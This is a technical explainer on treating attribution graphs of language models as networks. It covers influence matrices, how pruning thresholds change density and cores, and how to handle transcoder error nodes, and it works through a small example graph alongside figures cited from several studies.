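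The figure of a hundred active features per token is approximate. Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 88 for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 235 for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Goodfire reports 79 for GPT-2 Small. The number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes. Because edges run only forward, a ten-token prompt has 55 pairs of positions that edges can connect, counting each position paired with itself. If each token has 100 active features spread evenly over the layers, each pair of positions has 10,000 pairs of features. About half of these run from an earlier layer to a later one, which gives roughly 275,000 possible edges between features. A twenty-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions and just over a million possible edges.

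Most of these edges have nonzero weight. Mazur and colleagues merged each feature's positions into a single node by summing the edges, and typically still had 270,000 to 410,000 edges among 900 to 1,000 nodes before pruning. A forward-only graph of 1,000 nodes can have at most 499,500 edges, so more than half of the possible edges were present. Degree is therefore nearly as uninformative in an unpruned attribution graph as in a full component graph. Merging positions can also lose information, because a positive edge at one position can cancel a negative edge at another.

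### The influence matrix

Edge weights measure only direct effects, but a feature may act mainly through other features. Summing the signed contributions along every path includes these indirect effects, but the results can be hard to interpret. For example, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. At a token where one of two nested brackets had already closed, an opening-bracket feature contributed 314 per cent of the activation, and negative contributions, mainly from a closing-bracket feature, cancelled the excess.

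Ameisen and colleagues measure influence without signs. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the weights entering each node by their total so they add up to 1. Suppose the edges entering a feature have weights 5, −3 and 2. The feature's pre-activation is 4 (ignoring the constant), and the normalised shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares no longer show that the second source was suppressing the feature.

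A small graph with these shares can serve as a running example. It has two embedding nodes, E1 and E2, three features, F1 to F3, an error node, R, and an output, Y:

| Target | Share of its input from each source |
|---|---|
| F1 | E1 1.0 |
| F2 | E1 0.5, E2 0.5 |
| F3 | F1 0.5, F2 0.3, R 0.2 |
| Y | F3 0.6, F2 0.2, R 0.2 |

Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (Much network software expects sources in the rows, so an analyst may have to transpose the matrix to avoid reversing every arrow.) The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. For instance, the path E1→F1→F3→Y has a strength of 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The entries of A² are the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, those of A³ cover three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all together:

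B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because a graph that only runs forward has a longest path. In the example, the longest path has three edges, and these are the contributions to Y:

| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| E1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| F2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.38 |
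| R | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| E2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

E1 ranks second even though it has no direct edge to Y. The influences of E1, E2 and R add up to 1 because every path begins at a node with no inputs. All six influences add up to 2.28 because each path counts towards every node on it except Y. F2's influence of 0.38 therefore does not mean that it accounts for 38 per cent of a fixed total. When a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence over them, weighting each output by its probability.

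Influence predicts real effects fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the actual change in the second feature's activation. Influence also indicated how much removing a feature would change the model's predictions better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the experiments kept attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are then almost certain to match the edges, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

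The same calculation can measure how much influence passes through a chosen group of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They measured what proportion of the prompt's influence on the output passed through features for the planned word. On prompts that called for "an", this proportion tended to be higher when the model got the article right, although it was never large. In the running example, E1 and E2 have a combined influence of 0.68, of which 0.38 (56 per cent) passes through F2. This measure resembles betweenness, but it weights every path by its strength instead of counting only the shortest ones.

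### Per-layer and cross-layer graphs

The type of transcoder changes the shape of the graph, even for the same model and prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs by the average path length from embeddings to outputs, weighted by path strength. In the running example, two-edge paths carry 0.20 of the embeddings' influence and three-edge paths carry 0.48, so the average length is (2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.48) / 0.68, or about 2.7. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Each type had 10 million features.

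Much of the difference comes from repeated features. In many transformers, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades in relative terms unless later layers amplify it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

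The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but a network analyst could reach different conclusions from it than from the per-layer graph. A chain of per-layer nodes with a few strong connections each can become one cross-layer node whose outgoing edges combine the chain's effects at many layers. The first node in the chain may then rank as a hub only in the cross-layer graph, even though the model's computation is the same. Comparing degree, strength or path length between graphs therefore requires the same type of transcoder for all of them.

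### Open tools

Most researchers can now make these graphs without writing the method from scratch. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and returns the matrix of direct effects. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its PyPI page now also lists a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters, and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion. The library can save the raw graph before pruning, so an analyst can test how much the results depend on the pruning threshold. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a tool from the OpenMOSS research group that adds attention to the graphs.

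Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours to train on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for this step, which they used to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The library passes the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer to make the graphs, so the two libraries cover the whole process from training to adjacency matrix.

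## How much does the pruning threshold decide?

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with a million edges, so researchers usually prune the graph before they study it. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. It also changes the number of nodes, the density and the size of any core, which are the quantities a network analyst wants to measure.

### The two-step algorithm

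Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and edges second:

1. Compute each node's influence on the output, rank the nodes, and keep them from the top down until they account for about 80 per cent of the summed influence.
2. Delete all other nodes along with their edges. Rescale the remaining edge weights so that the shares entering each node add up to 1 again, and recompute influence.
3. Score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. (An output node has no influence on itself, so its probability is used instead.)
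4. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98 per cent of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand, to preserve the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. With the default settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they also report what happens at other node thresholds:

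| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still explains. Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces completeness by 0.17 and removes three-quarters of the nodes, which is worthwhile for someone who wants to read the graph. But it also lowers the highest possible degree from 235 to 54, which matters for someone counting connections, because a node with 50 connections would be unremarkable in the larger graph but connected to almost everything in the smaller one.

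### What happens to density and cores

The example from the previous section has seven nodes, nine edges and a total influence of 2.28. F3 has the most influence, with 26 per cent of the total. Adding the next three nodes, E1, F2 and R, brings the running total to 48, 64 and 79 per cent in turn, and F1 would bring it to 92 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm keeps F3, E1, F2 and R, drops F1 and E2, and keeps the output Y by rule.

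Papers differ even on whether to keep the node that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode drops it, whereas Hanna and Ameisen describe keeping the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, which would include F1. Keeping it would change the core here, though one node makes little difference in a large graph.

Removing F1 and E2 reduces the number of edges from nine to six. The number of possible edges, n(n − 1)/2, falls from 21 to 10, so density rises from 0.43 to 0.60. The 2-core shrinks from six nodes to four. E1 drops out despite having the second-highest influence, because one of its two connections was to F1.

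The edge threshold matters too. At 98 per cent it removes nothing from this small graph, since even the weakest edge has 9 per cent of the total score. At 80 per cent it would remove F2→Y and R→Y, leaving a graph with a density of 0.40 and no 2-core.

Pruning usually lowers the density of full-size graphs. A tenfold cut in nodes reduces the number of possible edges about a hundredfold, so a 500-fold cut in actual edges leaves the graph about a fifth as dense as before. Mazur and colleagues used the same 98 per cent edge threshold on their graphs of image generators, but their pruning cut nodes only about 2.4-fold and edges about 10-fold, leaving density at a little over half its original value. Because the same threshold can change density by different amounts, no standard correction can recover the original density from the pruned one.

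A threshold of 80 per cent also doesn't preserve 80 per cent of the paths. Removing a node breaks every path through it, including paths that begin at a node the algorithm keeps. In the example, the four surviving nodes hold 79 per cent of the summed influence, but the remaining paths carry only 51 per cent of the original path strength. The strength of paths that start at a prompt token falls from 0.68 to 0.19.

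The rescaling in step 2 then hides this loss. E1's strongest path to the output ran through F1, yet E1's influence rises from 0.49 to 0.56 when recomputed on the pruned graph, because the input to F2 and F3 is now divided among fewer sources. Analysts ranking nodes by influence should use the values from the full graph.

### Selection for one output

The algorithm chooses which nodes to keep by their influence on the outputs the researcher wants to explain, usually the candidates for a single next token. A node can have many connections but no influence on those outputs. Suppose the running example had another feature, G, that received input from all six nodes other than Y and helped the model write a later word. G would have six connections, more than any other node. But no path would lead from G to Y, so G's influence would be zero and the algorithm would remove it at any threshold below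 1.

Pruning matters a great deal in a search for general-purpose hubs. A feature that represents a text's topic might feed dozens of later features, only two of which affect the next token. The pruned graph would show the topic feature with two outgoing connections, or leave it out.

Some pruning methods also guarantee a path to the output, as the greedy search does for component graphs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes a graph whose nodes are layer-token pairs, then keeps only the part connected to the output, so every remaining node and edge lies on a path to the final prediction.

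The edge score creates a subtler bias because it multiplies an edge's share by its target's influence. If the cut-off score is 0.006, a node with an influence of 0.6 keeps every incoming edge with a share of at least 0.01, while a node with an influence of 0.06 keeps only those with a share of at least 0.1. Influential nodes therefore tend to have more incoming edges after pruning, even if they had no more than other nodes before it, so a correlation between in-degree and influence in a pruned graph is weak evidence that the model has hubs.

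Published statistics often come from graphs that have already been pruned. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes node counts, density and the shortest path from the prompt to the output on the pruned graph, and gives them to a classifier that checks a model's reasoning. This is reasonable for prediction, where a statistic only has to be useful, but interpreting the statistics is harder. The paper suggests that a highly fragmented graph may indicate a failed computation, but a graph can also fragment because the threshold removed the nodes that connected its parts.

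### The settings in use

Pruning settings vary between studies. By default, circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, keeps 80 per cent of node influence and 98 per cent of edge influence, with a maximum of 7,500 features. Hanna and Ameisen used the same values. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues kept 95 per cent of edge influence and at most 4,096 features, which left 50 to 200 features per circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) selects features up to 95 per cent of cumulative influence by default.

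The cap on features is a third round of pruning, applied before the other two. It affects only longer prompts. A cap of 7,500 removes a quarter of the features from a 100-token prompt with about 10,000 active features, but none from a ten-token prompt. Comparisons of short and long prompts can therefore mix different amounts of pruning even when every setting is the same.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured the effect of these choices by pruning the same graphs at different thresholds. The prompts were short factual questions and completions, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. One experiment used nine settings, including some that kept few nodes but many of their edges and others that did the reverse. On average, only about a third of the edges kept by at least one setting in a pair were kept by both (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). Parekh chose these settings to differ, so two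 more typical settings would probably agree better.

Another experiment used three settings, each looser than the last. Parekh's figures imply roughly these graph sizes:

| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,000 |

The middle row shows the usual defaults. The stricter setting cuts the number of edges by a factor of eleven, and the looser one nearly quadruples it. Few differences between prompts or models would be noticeable next to changes this large, so comparing studies that used different settings is of little use.

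### Thresholds in component graphs

Component graphs have the same problem. Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of τ, the ACDC threshold, between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step from the value they selected changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three, so size is roughly inversely proportional to τ, at least near that value.

Circuit sizes are difficult to compare across models because τ was selected separately for each one. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 80,581 edges in the full graph, of which ACDC kept 4.3 per cent in the smaller model and 2.6 per cent in the larger. The smaller model's τ was one step lower, which alone could explain the difference, so these figures don't establish that larger models use sparser circuits.

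Functional results were much less sensitive to the threshold. Makou and colleagues also measured how well a circuit found with one set of words worked on another set, and moving τ by one step changed the result by at most 5.5 percentage points. Claims about what a circuit can do may therefore be reliable even when claims about its size or density depend heavily on the threshold.

Instead of fixing τ, a researcher can fix the faithfulness that a circuit has to reach and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that the choice of target can reverse the conclusion. The study compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, one with ordinary further training and one with adversarial training, which teaches a model to cope with inputs altered to make it fail. Both were over 99 per cent accurate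 on the name task. Elimadi ranked edges using EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size, from a fixed list, that met each target:

| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a pruning threshold of 70 per cent, the ordinary model appears to have the simpler circuit, but at 95 per cent its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's and contains about half the edges in the full graph.

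The results at high faithfulness are more convincing because they held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for another pair of models trained on different text. The ordinary model's advantage at 70 per cent did not hold in the second pair, where the ordinary model needed 1,000 edges and the adversarially trained one needed 512. Elimadi argues that subgraphs below 85 per cent are too unfaithful to count as circuits. But hubs are easiest to see in sparse circuits, so network analysts have a reason to choose the low targets where the comparison is least reliable.

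### Lessons from brain networks

Brain researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because graphs of correlated activity connect almost every pair of regions or electrodes until the weak connections are removed. Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the threshold in *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, using EEG recordings from 146 sessions and five measures of synchronisation. They found that the graphs' global properties changed significantly with the threshold, and warned that this could lead studies to different conclusions.

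An absolute threshold keeps every connection above a fixed value. *A Comparative Study of Functional Connectivity Measures for Brain Network Analysis* explains that this produces graphs of different density for different people. If patients have weaker connections than healthy people, their graphs will be sparser, and an apparent loss of hubs may be due only to the lower density. *Multiscale EEG network alterations in adolescents with depressive symptoms* adds that a fixed threshold can break up the network when synchronisation is low and admit too much noise when it is high.

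A proportional threshold keeps the same percentage of connections in every graph, starting with the strongest. *Decreased variability of small-world propensity during non-response tasks in schizophrenia* uses one that gives each electrode ten connections on average. It cites earlier evidence that network properties are more stable across proportional thresholds than absolute ones, but notes that the field has no consensus. A drawback of proportional thresholds is that if a person has few strong connections, the threshold will fill that person's graph with weak ones.

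A consistency threshold keeps the connections whose strength varies least across many people. It can preserve a weak connection that everyone has, but tends to discard those that distinguish one person from another. The equivalent for language models would be to keep edges that are stable across prompts, which is possible only for features active on many prompts.

In component graphs, τ works much like an absolute threshold, and keeping the top k edges is a proportional one. The influence threshold for attribution graphs differs from both because it fixes the share of influence to keep and lets the number of nodes vary. An 80 per cent threshold keeps eight nodes if each of them has 10 per cent of the total influence, but 80 nodes if the influence is spread evenly over 100. Graphs for two prompts pruned at the same threshold can therefore differ in size and density because influence is more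 concentrated in one of them. That difference in concentration may be interesting, but an analyst can measure it directly from the full graph.

The reasons for pruning also differ. Brain researchers remove weak connections largely because measurement noise affects them the most. The weak edges in an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, so they have no such noise, and researchers prune mainly to make the graph readable. Weighted measures, such as strength and influence, can run on the full graph, but degree and k-cores still need a threshold because they ignore weights.

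### Measuring across a range of thresholds

Since no single threshold is correct, brain researchers commonly repeat the analysis at many. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Local Non-oscillatory Activity and Global-Network Properties in Parkinson's Disease* repeats it with 36 per cent of connections kept, then 34, and so on down to 4, following earlier advice that a result should be consistent across a broad range. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* reports results mainly at 15 per cent but repeats the analysis from 10 to 25 per cent. It uses these limits because sparser graphs start to lose nodes and denser ones include too many spurious connections.

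The same approach works for attribution graphs. These are the results for the running example at five node thresholds, with the edge threshold at 98 per cent throughout:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Edges | Density | Nodes in 2-core | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 9 | 0.43 | 6 | F2 and F3 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 8 | 0.53 | 6 | F3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 0.60 | 4 | F2, F3 and Y |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | F2 |
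| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | F3 and Y |

A researcher who used only a threshold of 0.95 would name F3 as the hub, and one who used only 0.7 would name F2. The table supports the weaker claim that both are in the 2-core at every threshold from 0.7 upwards. At 0.5 the graph is so fragmented that the results are not very useful for understanding the model. E1 remains but has no connections, because pruning has removed the nodes that carried its influence.

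Some studies summarise the whole range of thresholds in one number. *Altered Whole-Brain Functional Topological Organization and Cognitive Function in Type 2 Diabetes* computes each measure at densities from 0.05 to 0.5, in steps of 0.01, and takes the area under the curve. This avoids choosing a single threshold, but it can hide a reversal within the range. In Elimadi's comparison, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. Those figures don't show that the second model needed far fewer edges at high faithfulness. Publishing the full curve alongside any summary is safer.

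Parekh applies the idea to individual edges, giving each a stability score equal to the fraction of settings in which it survives. An edge that survives six of nine settings scores 0.67. Edges that survive every setting form the "core" (a list of stable edges, not a k-core), others that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". If each setting is simply looser than the last, the core is identical to the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this by combining strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. Calculating the scores adds about 5 per cent to the time needed to make the graph.

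The evidence that stable edges are the important ones is mixed. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least one setting. This supports the choice of nodes but doesn't test the edges. Parekh also compared edges by the share of the graph's total weight they retained. The core beat a random selection of the same size on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 of 50 with five.

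Varying the threshold also can't correct for the choice of output. Feature G in the earlier example has no influence on Y, so it would be missing from every pruned graph in the range and would have no stability score. An analyst has to go back to the full graph or trace the model's other outputs to find such a node.

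## What should be done with error nodes?

Some nodes that survive pruning are error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct and do not correspond to any unit of the model. An error node can have more connections than any feature, so an analyst has to decide how to treat error nodes before looking for hubs or cores.

Transcoders make errors because they use only a few features at a time and do not have a feature for every concept the model represents. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model. The error was 21.7 per cent for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, even though it had three times as many features.

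Error nodes have no incoming edges because the local replacement model treats each error as a fixed vector. This is a limitation of the method. Errors do have causes in the original model, where the MLP block computes this part of its output from the residual stream, like the rest. But an edge into a feature depends on that feature's encoder vector, and errors don't have one. Tracing an error's causes would mean going back through the block's nonlinear neurons, which transcoders are designed to avoid.

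In the worst cases, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request for malicious software written with misspellings and scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

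### Replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of path strength to the output that starts at token embeddings instead of error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and embeddings, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

In the running example, E1 and E2 have a combined influence of 0.68 and the error node R has 0.32, so the replacement score is 0.68. Completeness takes one more step:

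| Node with inputs | Weight | Share of input from R | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.28 | | 0.32 |

Completeness is 1 − 0.32 / 2.28, or about 0.86. It is higher than the replacement score because an error enters a path only once, at its start, while completeness averages over every edge on the path. Let L be the average number of edges on a path to the output, weighted by strength and counting paths from errors as well as tokens. Then

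completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / L

In the example, L is 2.28. Longer paths therefore raise completeness even when the same share of influence comes from errors.

This helps to explain a comparison that Ameisen and colleagues made on one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Each type of transcoder had 10 million features. The last column follows from the formula:

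| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

Nearly two-thirds of the path strength in the per-layer graph does not lead back to the prompt. This has little effect on the graph's completeness score, which is almost the same as the other graph's, because its paths are longer. The replacement score is therefore the better guide to routes through the whole model.

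Scores for pruned graphs are lower because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. Pruning the running example at a threshold of 0.8 removes F1 and E2, which lowers completeness from 0.86 to 0.59 and replacement from 0.68 to 0.19. Deleting the two nodes and rescaling the remaining shares before scoring would instead give a replacement score of 0.56. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes another variant, Neuronpedia's scoring for subgraphs, which counts only features in a labelled group as explained. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these procedures produced it.

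A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better scores either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) graphed whole conversations, with one node per feature per turn instead of per token. They compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a "nested" one, which also learns to reconstruct the average activation over a turn. The nested version had a slightly larger error on individual tokens (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher on both replacement and completeness. Both scores also rose with conversation length, for reasons the paper leaves open, so scores for short and long prompts may not be comparable.

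### Effects on hubs, paths and cores

An error node can easily rank as a hub. It combines everything the transcoder missed at its position, which might be one concept or hundreds, and it can send an edge to any feature in a later layer at the same or a later token. An error node in an early layer at the first token can therefore send edges to almost the whole graph. Its high out-degree or strength is a total over unknown contents, whereas a feature's total at least belongs to a single feature.

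Betweenness, by contrast, can understate the role of error nodes. An error node has no inputs, so no directed path can pass through it. Its directed betweenness is therefore always zero, however much information the model routes through that part of the MLP block. If the software ignores edge direction, an error node that feeds two otherwise unconnected features will appear to be a bridge between them.

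Error nodes can also hide real hubs, because they cut paths short. In the running example, paths from R to the output average 1.4 edges, compared with 2.7 for paths from the embeddings. Nothing in the graph rules out the possibility that R's contents were computed entirely from F2. If they were, F2's influence would be 0.70 instead of 0.38, and F2 would overtake F3 as the most influential node.

Before pruning, an attribution graph has one error node for each MLP block at each token. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, so it has 17 error nodes per token. With an average of 88 active features per token, about one node in six is an error node. A deeper model will have more error nodes even if its transcoder is just as accurate. Error nodes also count towards the pruning threshold, which leaves less of it for features. In the running example, R has 14 per cent of the summed influence.

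A k-core search treats error nodes like any other nodes. When the running example is pruned at 0.8, its 2-core consists of F2, F3, Y and the error node R. Without R, the core is the triangle F2, F3 and Y. Reporting the four-node core would mean counting a reconstruction failure as one of its members.

Error nodes cause more trouble when an analyst compares prompts because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, error terms are specific to one input. For example, the error node for layer 5 at the third token exists in the graph for almost every prompt, but its vector differs each time. If the analyst matches nodes by layer and position, error nodes may look like the most stable hubs in the data.

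### What the errors contain

A replacement model without error terms often disagrees with the original model, so the errors clearly matter to the output, and deleting them could remove more than noise. Most research on what the errors contain is about sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, so it is only indirect evidence about attribution graphs.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its norm (its overall size). Random noise would not be so predictable. They also reduced the remaining, nonlinear part of the error by using the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers. This suggests that features already in the graph supply some of the missing inputs to error nodes.

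Some of the structure is information the autoencoder never learned to represent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies autoencoders trained on web text to other data. The clearest leftover structure appeared in computer code and involved features that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level details in web text. The scrambled request is probably a more extreme case of the same problem.

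Some of the error is not useful to the model, however. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divides the error into a part aligned with the direction that affects the model's prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the small aligned part back to the reconstruction lowered the cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) by 0.111, while adding the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. Unusually, the model predicted text better with this autoencoder's reconstructions than with the original activations, so the result may not be typical.

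Errors also change when other parts of the model change, although an attribution graph treats them as fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. When a feature drops out, the reconstruction jumps even if the model's activation barely moves, so the error changes to make up the difference.

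Li then used the features to predict how such interventions would affect subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, while holding the error fixed. Predictions that allowed for the new selection of features were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.237 for assuming no effect and 0.146 for predictions that ignored the new selection. Allowing for the new selection described the features more accurately but made the output predictions worse, because they left out the matching change in the error.

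The jumps were far smaller in an autoencoder that used ReLU, since its features fade in and out gradually. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use JumpReLU features, which switch on abruptly, so they could have the same problem, but Li did not test any.

### Keep, delete or merge?

Deleting error nodes is the simplest treatment, and some researchers leave them out from the start. The graphs in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) have only input, feature and output nodes, like those in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. The analyst can then either leave the other shares alone or renormalise them, so that each node's remaining inputs add up to 1 again. These are the results for the unpruned running example:

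| Measure | Keep R | Delete R | Delete R and renormalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Nodes in 2-core | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest degree | F2 and F3 | F2 | F2 |
| Influence of F3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Influence of F1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Influence of E1 and E2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Deleting R does not change any other node's influence, because no path runs through R. It does change degree, in a way that favours nodes the transcoder explains well. F3 loses a connection and falls behind F2, although F3 may have just as many inputs in the model.

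Renormalising is harder to justify because it assumes that the missing input came from the same sources as the explained input, in the same proportions. F1's influence rises by more than half because both F3 and Y, which lie on its path to the output, had error inputs. In a more extreme case, a feature might get 95 per cent of its input from an error node and 5 per cent from one other feature. After renormalisation, that other feature would appear to be its only cause. Both scores would also be 1, so anyone who receives only the finished graph would not see the problem.

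Merging error nodes reduces their number but keeps their influence in the graph. Mazur and colleagues, whose image generators process text and images in separate streams, sum the errors over all positions to get one node for each layer and stream, and they exempt these nodes from pruning. They also make separate nodes for truncation errors, which hold the contributions of features that the algorithm did not have the budget to trace. This is useful because it keeps those contributions separate from what the transcoder missed.

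Merging error nodes across positions keeps their number from growing with the length of the prompt, but it makes each one more likely to look like a hub. If ten error nodes in one layer each feed 20 features and have none in common, the merged node has 200 connections. Its strength could still be too low if contributions from different positions cancel. Merged nodes are useful for accounting, but they shouldn't be ranked with features.

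Another option is to exclude graphs below a minimum completeness. Ameisen and colleagues use their scores partly to flag prompts on which the method performs poorly, and a graph like the one for the scrambled request is of little use to a network analyst. But a minimum also changes which prompts the study covers. It favours text that resembles the transcoder's training data and, if Der and colleagues' result applies more widely, longer prompts. A better transcoder might not remove this bias, since Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly perform poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. The choice of score also matters. A minimum completeness of 0.75 would admit both graphs of the "telephone" prompt, while a minimum replacement score of 0.5 would admit only the cross-layer one.

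An analyst can keep every graph and record how much influence its error nodes have. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* includes the total and average influence of error nodes among its classifier's inputs. A network analyst can use the same statistics to check whether an apparent difference in hubs or density between two sets of prompts comes from a difference in reconstruction error.

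For most purposes, the safest approach is to keep error nodes when computing influence, then leave them out, without renormalising, when ranking hubs or searching for cores. Each candidate hub should be reported with the share of its input that comes from error nodes. F3's share is 20 per cent, which is small enough to take its other connections seriously. A feature with a share of 90 per cent may still be a hub, but the graph contains little information about what feeds it.

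## Which connections does the graph leave out or alter?

Error nodes mark where a transcoder failed, but other gaps in an attribution graph are unmarked. A graph with high completeness and replacement scores can therefore still lack a hub that exists in the model, or contain one that does not.

### Frozen attention

The local replacement model freezes attention patterns, so the graph shows what information the heads moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally". These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the heads attended to "Sally". In simpler models, the reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time and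 the current word is "Aunt" again. Features that carry this information get no edge for directing attention, so they could rank near the bottom of a list of hubs even though the output depends on them.

The graph probably also leaves out influence through attention patterns in less obvious cases. When the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on attention patterns. They also report that freezing attention makes the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts.

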